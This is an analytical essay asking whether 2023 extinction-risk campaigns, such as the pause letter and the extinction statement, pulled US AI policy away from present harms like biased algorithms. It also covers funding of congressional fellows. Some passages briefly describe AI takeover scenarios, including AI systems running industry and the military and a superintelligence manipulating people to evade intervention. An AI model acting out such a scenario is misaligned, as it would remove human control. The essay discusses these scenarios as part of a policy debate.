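# Did Extinction-Risk Advocacy Divert the 2023 AI Policy Agenda from Present Harms?

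## The 2023 dispute and the two camps

In 2023, after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT, American politicians began to focus seriously on artificial intelligence, and the people who studied its dangers argued publicly about which dangers should come first. One side warned that future AI systems might end humanity. The other side studied the damage that AI systems were already doing in welfare offices, police departments and workplaces. It charged that the warnings about extinction left these present harms with less attention from lawmakers than they would otherwise have had.

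### Present harms, catastrophic risk and extinction risk

Present harms come from AI systems already in use and include biased decisions, workplace monitoring, faulty facial recognition and loss of privacy. In a well-known Dutch case, the tax authority relied on risk profiles created with AI systems, wrongly accused families of fraud and told them to pay back large sums. Tens of thousands of families fell into poverty as a result, according to *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023).

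Catastrophic risk covers a wide range of possible mass harms, such as AI-assisted biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cite a 2022 example in which researchers showed that a model meant to design medicines could generate novel biochemical weapons.

Extinction risk, the most extreme risk in that class, is the possibility that advanced AI ends humanity through misuse or loss of control. Many writers call it existential risk, or x-risk. It can only be illustrated with a scenario, and the one Brauner and Chan describe starts with ordinary competition. Firms replace expensive workers with AI systems and skimp on testing to deploy sooner. The systems gradually take over the running of industry, management and the military. If nobody has learned by then how to make such systems reliably do what people intend, systems whose goals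 conflict with humanity's could marginalize people or wipe them out.

These examples rest on very different evidence. The Dutch scandal happened, the weapons result demonstrated what a model could produce, and the extinction scenario is a forecast. Much of the dispute is about how much such a forecast should influence legislation.

The two camps also overlap more than their definitions suggest. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, co-wrote a 2022 paper arguing that AI could already influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war. AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks", Dori-Hacohen said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Anyone who sorts hearings or bills into "present" and "extinction" has to decide where such arguments belong, and that decision affects the count.

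### US AI policy before 2023

The best single guide to what the White House worried about before ChatGPT is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). It came out on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before the chatbot did, after a year of public consultation. It sets out five protections:

- Automated systems should be safe and effective, which means that developers test them before use and monitor them afterwards.
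- Algorithms should not discriminate.
- People should have a say over how others use data about them, and should be free from unchecked surveillance.
- People should know when an automated system is in use and how it reached a result that affects them.
- People should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human being who can put a problem right.

All five protections concern present harms. The launch announcement, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022), describes the people they are meant to protect: fathers whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, a student whom AI video surveillance falsely flagged for cheating, and Black patients who missed out on a kidney transplant after an AI rated their disease as less serious. None of the protections deals with loss of control over advanced AI. Even the first, which covers safety,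 is about whether a given product works without harming the people it affects.

The Blueprint was only one part of federal AI policy. The armed forces and intelligence agencies had their own AI principles, a December 2020 executive order covered the government's own use of AI, and Congress was considering privacy bills. But when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit on the extinction side of the dispute, described earlier US work on AI policy in its newsletter, it gave the Blueprint as one of two examples. The other was a voluntary risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.

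The Blueprint was also weak. Its disclaimer describes it as a non-binding white paper that does not constitute government policy. Officials expected enforcement to come sector by sector, according to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022). For example, the health department would look at AI in medicine and the housing department at discrimination in house prices. So in late 2022 the accountability agenda had the White House's attention but very little law behind it, and a fair test of whether it was later displaced has to start from that low base.

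The kinds of government action that came later differ a good deal in legal force. At a hearing, a congressional committee questions witnesses and records their answers. This has no legal force, and a law may or may not follow. A bill is a proposed law. It binds nobody until both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto, and most bills never get a vote. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It binds them without a vote in Congress, but only within powers that the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president, and a later president can cancel it. President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, lasted until January 2025. Congress can therefore hold hearings on a subject for a year without changing the law, and the law can also change after few or no hearings.

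### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT as a free research preview on 30 November 2022. The program could hold a conversation and write computer code. Staff ran a betting pool on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users in five days, according to an account that the programmer Willison (2023) reposted.

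GPT-4, a stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023. OpenAI reported that it passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI also acknowledged in the announcement that GPT-4 still made up facts and showed various biases. In the dispute that followed, those worried about extinction could cite the speed of the improvement, and those worried about present harms could cite the faults of a product already on sale.

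The pause letter followed two weeks later. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March but became public on 28 March. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by the next day, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count eventually passed 31,000. The early list was partly unreliable because pranksters had added some names before the institute tightened its checks.

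The letter asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace them, and it is often remembered for that concern about runaway machines. It also asked about propaganda and the automation of jobs. It called for new regulators, outside audits, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for technical safety research. Several of these measures would help with present harms as much as with future ones.

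The first work cited in the open letter's footnotes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The title refers to such models stringing words together from patterns in their training text without grasping their meaning. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, published a critical reply on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and said they had proposed these themselves two years earlier. But they said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good parts (English text as reproduced in Techdirt's *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking*). They traced the hype to longtermism, the view that the very long-run future should weigh heavily in what people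 do now, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm.

Gebru and colleagues named three ongoing harms that they said the letter left out: the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This is partly unfair, because the letter did raise machine-made propaganda and said that decisions about AI should not rest with "unelected tech leaders", a line Gebru and colleagues endorsed. They were right about the rest. The letter does not mention racial bias, surveillance, or the workers who filter training data. Gebru and colleagues instead wanted regulation that forces companies to disclose their training data and model designs and holds them responsible for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants at automated borders, gig workers, and artists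 whose work the companies had taken.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, granted that the long-term concerns were valid but wrote, in a post quoted by Techdirt, that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Reuters that both short-term and long-term risks should be taken seriously. The institute said the same in its published answers. It listed discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers among its concerns and cited its support for the European Union's AI Act.

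The argument widened in May. On 8 May, 16 women and nonbinary experts, many from the Global South, criticised the news media for relying so heavily on wealthy white men to explain AI's dangers, in Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023). On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that day that more than 350 people had signed it.

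The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* drew attention because of its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research; the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and Ted Lieu, a sitting member of Congress. Unlike the pause letter, the statement proposed no particular law, so its effect on legislation is harder to trace. The accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said it was crucial to address the harm people were already feeling, but the one-sentence statement reported in the news did not include this point.

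A week later, Burrell (2023) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* that the statement seemed "intent on drowning out other priorities and conversations about AI". In June, scholars from the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) issued their own statement. They told policymakers that research had long anticipated the harms of AI, and that tools to deal with them already existed and only had to be used. More than 250 people eventually signed.

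### The two camps

Safety groups are the nonprofits, funders and researchers whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The two most important in the 2023 dispute were the Future of Life Institute, which MIT physicist Tegmark founded with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, and the Center for AI Safety, led by Dan Hendrycks. Donors with technology fortunes support some of this work, and the Musk Foundation was a major donor to Tegmark's institute. Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, advised on the pause letter. The heads of the AI companies also signed the extinction statement, which fed suspicion that the statement served the industry. Brauner and Chan, who had helped gather the signatures, answered that most signatories were academics who did not work for the industry.

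Accountability researchers, the critics in the dispute, are mainly concerned with present harms and the power of the firms that cause them. Many have worked inside those firms. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", started Google's "Ethical AI" team and hired Gebru to help lead it, as she later told a Senate committee (Mitchell 2024). Emily Bender, another co-author, is a linguist at the University of Washington. The camp's institutions include DAIR, the AI Now Institute, Data & Society (where Burrell directed research) and Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. At least three signatories of the June statement had worked in the White House: Alondra Nelson, who led the office that wrote the Blueprint, Sorelle Friedler, an assistant director there, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised on the document.

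Academics often call the two fields "AI safety" and "AI ethics". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the split makes little sense because both fields try to reduce harm from AI. But they find that safety researchers often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal to their subject. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and more than 80% of the collaborations in them stayed within one field. This figure measures co-authorship and is not direct evidence about lobbying. Since half of the period falls in 2023 or later, the dispute itself may also have deepened the divide.

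Some people belonged to both camps. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed the extinction statement in May and the FAccT statement in June. So did Alan Chan, who had volunteered on the extinction statement. VentureBeat reported that Nelson, after signing in June, cited a working group's view that present-day harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both needed urgent attention. Some organisations also addressed both concerns. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* endorsed three measures aimed at present harms. Two of them, legal liability for AI developers and closer scrutiny of how they build their models, came from an AI Now policy brief. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter on both present harms and emerging threats.

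Endorsements of this kind are easy to make, though, and the critics' complaint was about how politicians would use their limited time. Few of them accused safety groups of denying that bias or surveillance exist. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical study of what it calls the "Distraction Argument", treats it as a separate question whether talk of existential risk causes politicians to focus on future AI. It might not, since ChatGPT was enough by itself to put AI of every kind on the agenda, and a politician could worry about future systems and still act on present ones. Nobody can observe a 2023 with ChatGPT but no extinction campaign, so we can only judge indirectly whether present harms received less attention, and less action, from US policymakers than they would have without the campaign.

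## The critics' argument and what would make it true

The critics usually called the effect "distraction", but they used the word for several complaints. Some said that talk of extinction used up the little time Congress was willing to give AI. Others said that it pushed lawmakers toward rules that suited the largest firms, that it displaced people who studied present harms from the discussion, or that companies used it to avoid rules on products already on sale. These claims are independent, so evidence that settles one may have no bearing on another.

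### Lawmakers' limited time

Politico interviewed Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the Brown University computer scientist who had worked on the Blueprint, for its October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He complained of a sense that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying ...". If lawmakers use that one shot on extinction, they have nothing left for faulty facial recognition or biased hiring software.

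The critics' argument holds only if the time Congress gives to AI stays roughly constant, whatever happens in the news, and if Congress would have spent the hours on present harms had it not spent them on extinction risk. But a committee that skipped a hearing on rogue AI might have held one on competition with China instead, or on farm subsidies.

Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesperson for the think tank RAND, told Politico that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks "at the same time" as other effects of AI. He is probably right about analysts, since a think tank with more money can hire more of them. But Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, where issues compete for the same limited time.

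Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal and a former Google employee, objected to putting existential risk ahead of present harms. In an interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said the existential arguments imply that everyone should wait until a danger reaches the most privileged people before treating it as big enough to matter. On this view, low-wage workers already face the danger. Joy Buolamwini made a related case in *Unmasking AI* (2023), which criticises the focus on existential risk and moves from lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites that passage as an example of loose terminology, but the looseness may be deliberate. A writer who thinks AI is already taking people's lives or freedom has reason to object when others reserve the word "existential"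 for the death of everyone at once.

These are claims about what lawmakers ought to put first, and they could be correct even if extinction risk never displaced a hearing on bias. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) comes closer to explaining why extinction might get lawmakers' time ahead of present harms. Hardly anyone favours human extinction, so the subject can look neutral, while present harms are harder to quantify and raise divisive political questions. A politician who wants to look serious about AI without picking a fight might well prefer to focus on extinction. This is a plausible guess about politicians' motives, but it would need to be checked against what they did.

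### Licensing and the large firms

By the autumn of 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had put forward a legislative framework that included licensing, which would require firms to get government permission before they develop or release the most capable AI models. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies would be able to meet such a requirement, and that it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had made the same point in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the day of the extinction statement, writing that the industry leaders who signed the statement had proposed interventions that "would further cement their power".

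This complaint could be true even if Congress had time to consider both extinction risk and present harms, and counting hearings alone would not reveal it. Lawmakers could hold as many hearings on bias as before and still pass a law about who may train a large model, which would do nothing for a tenant rejected by a screening program.

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder on the safety side, replied that the critics had the economics backwards, because rules for the most advanced models would put costs on companies "that already have vast resources" and leave start-ups with less dangerous systems alone. Levine is right about start-ups that build small products, but one that wants to compete with OpenAI at the top of the market would need the licence too, and would have less money to get it. Raji had this kind of competitor in mind. The industry was divided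 over licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

### Who gets a seat

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. One of its two main complaints was that the doomsday story let a small group of technology executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks and rules. Lazar and colleagues likewise wanted policymakers to listen to groups missing from the list of signatories, many of which had warned for years about AI's effects on society but received much less attention.

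Some evidence suggests that seats were scarce. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This supports the complaint about executives, but it is weaker evidence that extinction talk put them there, because senators also call executives to hearings on social media or antitrust. The critics were also not shut out altogether. Raji attended the first of the AI Insight Forums, the closed meetings that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted that autumn, and Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, addressed the forum on "doomsday scenarios" as head of the research institute Data & Society.

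*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, notes that leaders in AI ethics had not signed the pause letter or the extinction statement, and says that both lacked their input as a result. Some of these critics were absent by choice, since Timnit Gebru and her co-authors answered the pause letter with a statement against it. To show that extinction-risk advocates displaced the critics, one would need to know whom the organisers of a hearing or forum would have invited if nobody had been talking about extinction.

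### Distant dangers as a way to deflect rules

The harshest version of the charge is about the companies' motives. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) quotes the *Nature* editorial, which compared the talk of doomsday to "a magician's sleight of hand" and said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". In May 2023, the week Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, Meredith Whittaker also called his alarm a distraction and named the corporations that control AI as the real danger (Fast Company Middle East, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*).

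Gebru's version of the argument is about who gets the blame. If the danger comes from a future machine, no company has yet done anything wrong. In remarks that Data & Society published, Gebru said that people had begun to ask what a superintelligent machine would do, when they should be asking about the people "amassing power, exploiting the environment, and stealing data". DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says more soberly that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

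In the summer of 2023, AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments about "the most significant sources of AI risks". In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender called these commitments toothless and said they hinted at an apocalypse instead of dealing with real harms. They also accused corporate labs of publishing weak research that misdirects regulators toward imaginary scenarios.

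But some people in the industry took the critics' side on extinction. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called the existential threat a "completely bonkers distraction" when there were "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss (Confino, 2023, *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*). Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, also thought that current problems deserved full attention. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the four people who wrote the essay on the "illusion" of existential risk, is a vice president at Google. So we can't tell from a firm's commercial interest which kind of danger its executives will talk about. They can dismiss extinction as science fiction if the firm wants no rules, or take it very seriously if the firm wants rules it can afford. A firm that warned about extinction in public while its lobbyists worked to weaken a bill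 on bias or privacy would be better evidence of deflection.

### How attention to one risk could crowd out another

Richards and colleagues explained most fully how the diversion would work. Their essay in the magazine Noema, a response to the extinction statement, starts from the premise that resources are limited. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many risks, and money spent on one problem cannot be spent on another. Attention is also limited, and people tend to focus on what others are focusing on, so a whole public debate can settle on one subject. Regulators then write rules with that subject in mind, which may suit other problems badly.

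Their example is a limit on the open release of AI models and training data. Such a limit makes sense for someone who fears that an autonomous system could spread across networks beyond human control, but it could also make it harder for regulators to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. They also imagine requiring researchers to fill in questionnaires about how their work might affect existential risk, which could take time from checking whether the work is reproducible or whether a model amplifies bias.

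If people copy each other's worries, a one-sentence statement with famous names on it could move a whole agenda, whereas if everyone decided separately, one more worry would take only a little time from the others. But copying could also draw in people who had never thought about AI before. Richards and colleagues partly concede this. They say that talk of rogue AI could be useful because it draws the attention of policymakers and the public to AI safety, though they worry that it may backfire.

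They also write that putting existential risk first may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Scarcity cannot establish this asymmetry, since an hour that a committee spends on hiring software is also an hour it does not spend on engineered viruses. The asymmetry holds only if fixing today's systems also protects people from future ones. Richards and colleagues argue that it does. To do without humans, an AI would first need automated mines, factories and power plants, or control of weapons, and people could intervene at each stage. Teaching the public to resist AI-written scams would also help against a machine that tried to gain power by manipulating people. *Examining Popular Arguments* rejects this defence, arguing that a superintelligence could probably get resources without human help and talk its way past anyone who tried to intervene, and a reader who agrees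 will not accept the asymmetry.

Part of the disagreement is about how to weigh a risk's probability against its severity. The expected harm from a risk is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. If the damage from extinction is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected harm infinite, and extinction outranks every ordinary harm. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, and point out that nobody sets priorities this way. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on asteroids and much more on clean energy. Price, a Cambridge philosopher who has directed research on existential risk, replies that the comparison fails because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Price also holds that the worse a disaster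 would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it.

I don't need to settle that dispute to ask what happened in 2023.

Whether extinction risk is serious does not settle whether warnings about it drew attention away from present harms. If Price is right that the risk deserves a good deal of lawmakers' time, present harms could still have lost attention, though the loss might have been justified. Even if Richards and colleagues are right that the risk is remote, Congress could have ignored the warnings, in which case they took no attention from present harms.

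### The "Distraction Argument" and its rebuttal

Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk and five colleagues put the charge into a form that philosophers can check in *Examining Popular Arguments*. Their "Distraction Argument" has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI; technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation; AI companies frame public debate around future risks; and political leaders focus their legislative proposals on future AI.
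2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.

Critics argue that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. For each effect they allege, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge is largely unsupported.

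They are most convincing on investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth than warnings about extinction. They also argue that executives dominate policy debates in many industries because of their money and power, and that tobacco and energy executives usually played down risks.

The reconstruction leaves out licensing. In it, executives argue for self-regulation, whereas Raji and Lazar and colleagues complained that executives were asking for government rules that would protect their position. Rebutting the first complaint does not answer the second. The reconstruction also groups four effects together, though a critic needs only one of them. If Congress has only one chance to legislate on AI, for example, the critic's argument doesn't depend on whether investment rose.

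Most of the evidence on companies and politicians comes from outside 2023, the year in question. To show that companies care about present harms, Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive, who in February 2024 called biased output from the company's image generator "unacceptable". They also cite a July 2024 complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. But a company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still prefer to discuss distant dangers with senators, and it can silence its employees while its chief executive talks about extinction.

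Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on California for their evidence about politicians. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. This shows that a governor could act on present harms during the extinction debate, but it is weak evidence about Congress in 2023, a different legislature with different habits. Even in California, the veto came after legislators had already spent their time on the bill. The Biden administration's executive order, which Swoboda and colleagues also cite, is better evidence because it is federal, dates from 2023 and covers bias, fraud and job losses.

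Their only evidence that attention is not always zero-sum is a 2023 forum post by Grunewald, which they also use to argue that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. They call this evidence "suggestive", which is fair. They also grant that some distraction is possible, for example if people worried about extinction see little use in removing bias from training data.

Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so one of the seven has a professional stake in the answer. That is a reason to check the evidence, which has the gaps described above. But it does not make the reasoning wrong, and the point about ChatGPT would be just as good if a critic had made it. The paper mainly establishes that the critics had not proved their case, which leaves open whether they were right.

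### How present harms could gain

Safety groups and their allies had several reasons to expect that present harms would get as much attention as before, or even more. The simplest is that total attention to AI can grow. A senator who reads about extinction in May may ask for a briefing in June and learn there about facial recognition. The briefing might not cover that, but Congress had given AI so little time before 2023 that it could easily give more.

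Present harms may also add to extinction risk. A risk factor is something that would not destroy humanity by itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with, and the usual example is a war between great powers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), written before the dispute began, argues that AI already acts as a risk factor when it strengthens state surveillance, adds to the power of large corporations or spreads disinformation. If the paper is right, a person who cares only about extinction has a reason to care about surveillance today, though it is unclear whether any lawmaker reasons this way.

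Brauner and Chan, who had both signed the extinction statement, argued in TIME that present and future harms have the same causes. Developers do not know how to make AI systems do exactly what they intend, and competition rewards them for releasing systems too early. They give the example of a health system that meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but whose software used past spending to estimate need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan fear the same kind of mistake in a far more powerful system.

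Brauner and Chan propose four measures: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on AI's social effects. Audits support their view best, since auditors have already found bias in facial recognition and could also look for signs that a model evades human control. Oversight of computing power fits less well. The Dutch tax authority accused families of fraud without using a giant data centre, so a government that watched only the largest data centres would have missed it. Brauner and Chan admit that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk. When it does, lawmakers have to choose, and the signatories' sincere wish for action on both is not evidence of what lawmakers chose.

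### Why counting hearings is not enough

The matter is hard to settle with numbers, as an invented example shows. Suppose Congress held 10 hearings on AI in the year before the campaign, 8 of them on present harms. The next year it held 30, with 15 on present harms and 15 on extinction. The number of hearings on present harms nearly doubled, but their share of all AI hearings fell from 80% to 50%.

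Hearings on present harms rose from 8 to 15, but their share fell from 80% to 50%. A defender of the campaign can cite the increase and a critic can cite the smaller share, but neither figure shows the campaign's effect. Measuring that effect requires comparing the 15 hearings with the number that would have taken place without the campaign.

Suppose that ChatGPT alone would have raised the total to 25 hearings, with the old share of 80% on present harms. Then 20 hearings would have dealt with present harms, so the campaign displaced 5 of them, even though the number of such hearings still rose. If ChatGPT alone would have produced only 15 hearings, 12 would have dealt with present harms at the same share, so the campaign added 3, even though the share fell. The break-even point is about 19 hearings, because 80% of 19 is roughly 15.

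The old share may also be the wrong one to use, because GPT-4 might have made some senators nervous about extinction without any open letters. If 60% of those 25 hearings would have been on present harms without the campaign, the answer is 15 again, and the campaign made no difference. The observed figures are the same in all of these cases.

It therefore helps to look for evidence that would differ between these cases, such as what happened to bills that were already moving before May 2023 and whether officials dropped plans they had announced. The table lists what we would expect to see if the campaign displaced present harms, drew more attention to them, or had no effect on them. Other causes can produce the same signs. For example, a privacy bill can stall in any year because the parties disagree.

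| | Hearings | Bills | Executive orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Committees drop or postpone planned sessions on present harms and hold sessions on extinction instead | Bills on bias or privacy lose sponsors or time, while licensing bills advance | Officials drop or weaken protections that they had already planned |
| Expansion | Sessions that begin with extinction lead to further sessions on present harms | Sponsors add protections against present harms to bills on catastrophic risk, or cite the warnings in new bills on present harms | Officials use the urgency about extinction to add stronger protections against present harms |
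| No effect | Sessions on present harms follow interest in ChatGPT, whatever the timing of the extinction warnings | Bills on present harms advance or stall for the same reasons as before | Officials carry out earlier plans on present harms, with or without new sections on catastrophic risk |

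## Reporting on money and staff in Washington

On 13 October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the fullest account of how money from the safety side reached Congress. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The organisation is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

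### Fellows in Senate offices

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find a post in Washington for a year or two. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal, who with Josh Hawley had just proposed licensing, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

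These were very good positions for such a small group. The first class, which started in 2022, had only 15 fellows, according to Open Philanthropy, and some of them worked on biosecurity. Photographs from the first AI Insight Forum show at least two Horizon fellows in the room. On its page for applicants, Open Philanthropy said congressional fellows should expect to brief members of Congress and help with "drafting legislation".

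Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". His description of the staffers as the industry's depends on the funder's financial ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no shares. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

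The congressional offices gave Politico answers of varying usefulness:

- Heinrich's office said that the senator decides policy and that senior aides supervise the fellow.
- Young's office said that its fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking".
- Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, only that the senator makes "his own, independent decisions on policy".
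- Rounds's office did not respond.
- An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research.

If those answers are accurate, two of the posts had less to do with AI rules than the headline implied. The post in Blumenthal's office matters most for the complaint about licensing, but his office declined to answer.

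It is also unclear whom the fellows replaced, if anyone. Congress had few staff with technical training, and free experts were in demand. According to Open Philanthropy's page, a hundred offices wanted one of the 30 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2019, and a year later each fellow from another programme, TechCongress, received seven offers. An office that took a Horizon fellow may therefore otherwise have had no AI specialist. But the interests of a senator's only AI specialist are likely to shape what the senator hears about.

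### Whether Horizon screened for beliefs

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, told Politico that the programme does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said that even before Horizon became independent, Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows".

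Early documents are hard to reconcile with this. In its 2021 call for the first cohort, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Open Philanthropy listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" as the first of three criteria, ahead of fitness for policy work and technical expertise. Politico found softer wording in an August 2022 document, which said the programme would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks but did not expect them to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's page about the programme no longer included that language.

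Part of the disagreement is about dates. Zwetsloot's denial was in the present tense, and Horizon may well have had no such test by 2023. Levine's denial covers the earlier period. It may be true in a narrow sense, because Zwetsloot ran the first round as a consultant and later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, for *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that the relationship was "really hands-off". But the criterion was in the call, regardless of who applied it. Most fellows from that round could stay for up to two years, so some of the people the criterion helped select could still have been in their posts when Schumer's forums began.

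People can be interested in the long-term effects of AI without believing that it will probably kill everyone, and they can also work on present harms. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellows' work included "auditing A.I. tools for equity". He is the director and chose this example himself, and we can't tell from it how common such work was, especially in the Senate.

### Grants and a licensing proposal

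The fellowships were a small part of the money. Politico listed much larger grants from Open Philanthropy to research organisations that advise the government.

| Recipient | What it does | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort of fellows | Work on AI or biosecurity policy in Washington | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Research on technology and security | $55 million | Before its 2019 launch |
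| CSET | As above | $42 million | 2021 |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy; organised the extinction statement | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
| RAND | Research on potential risks from advanced AI | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND | Research on biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |

These grants come to about $121 million, but not all of that was money for the extinction campaign. CSET received four-fifths of it, all before ChatGPT existed. Its spokesperson said that it has "complete and independent discretion" over its research and that some of its researchers emphasise AI's real-world harms. The grants most relevant to the 2023 dispute, those to the Center for AI Safety and to RAND for work on AI, total less than $11 million.

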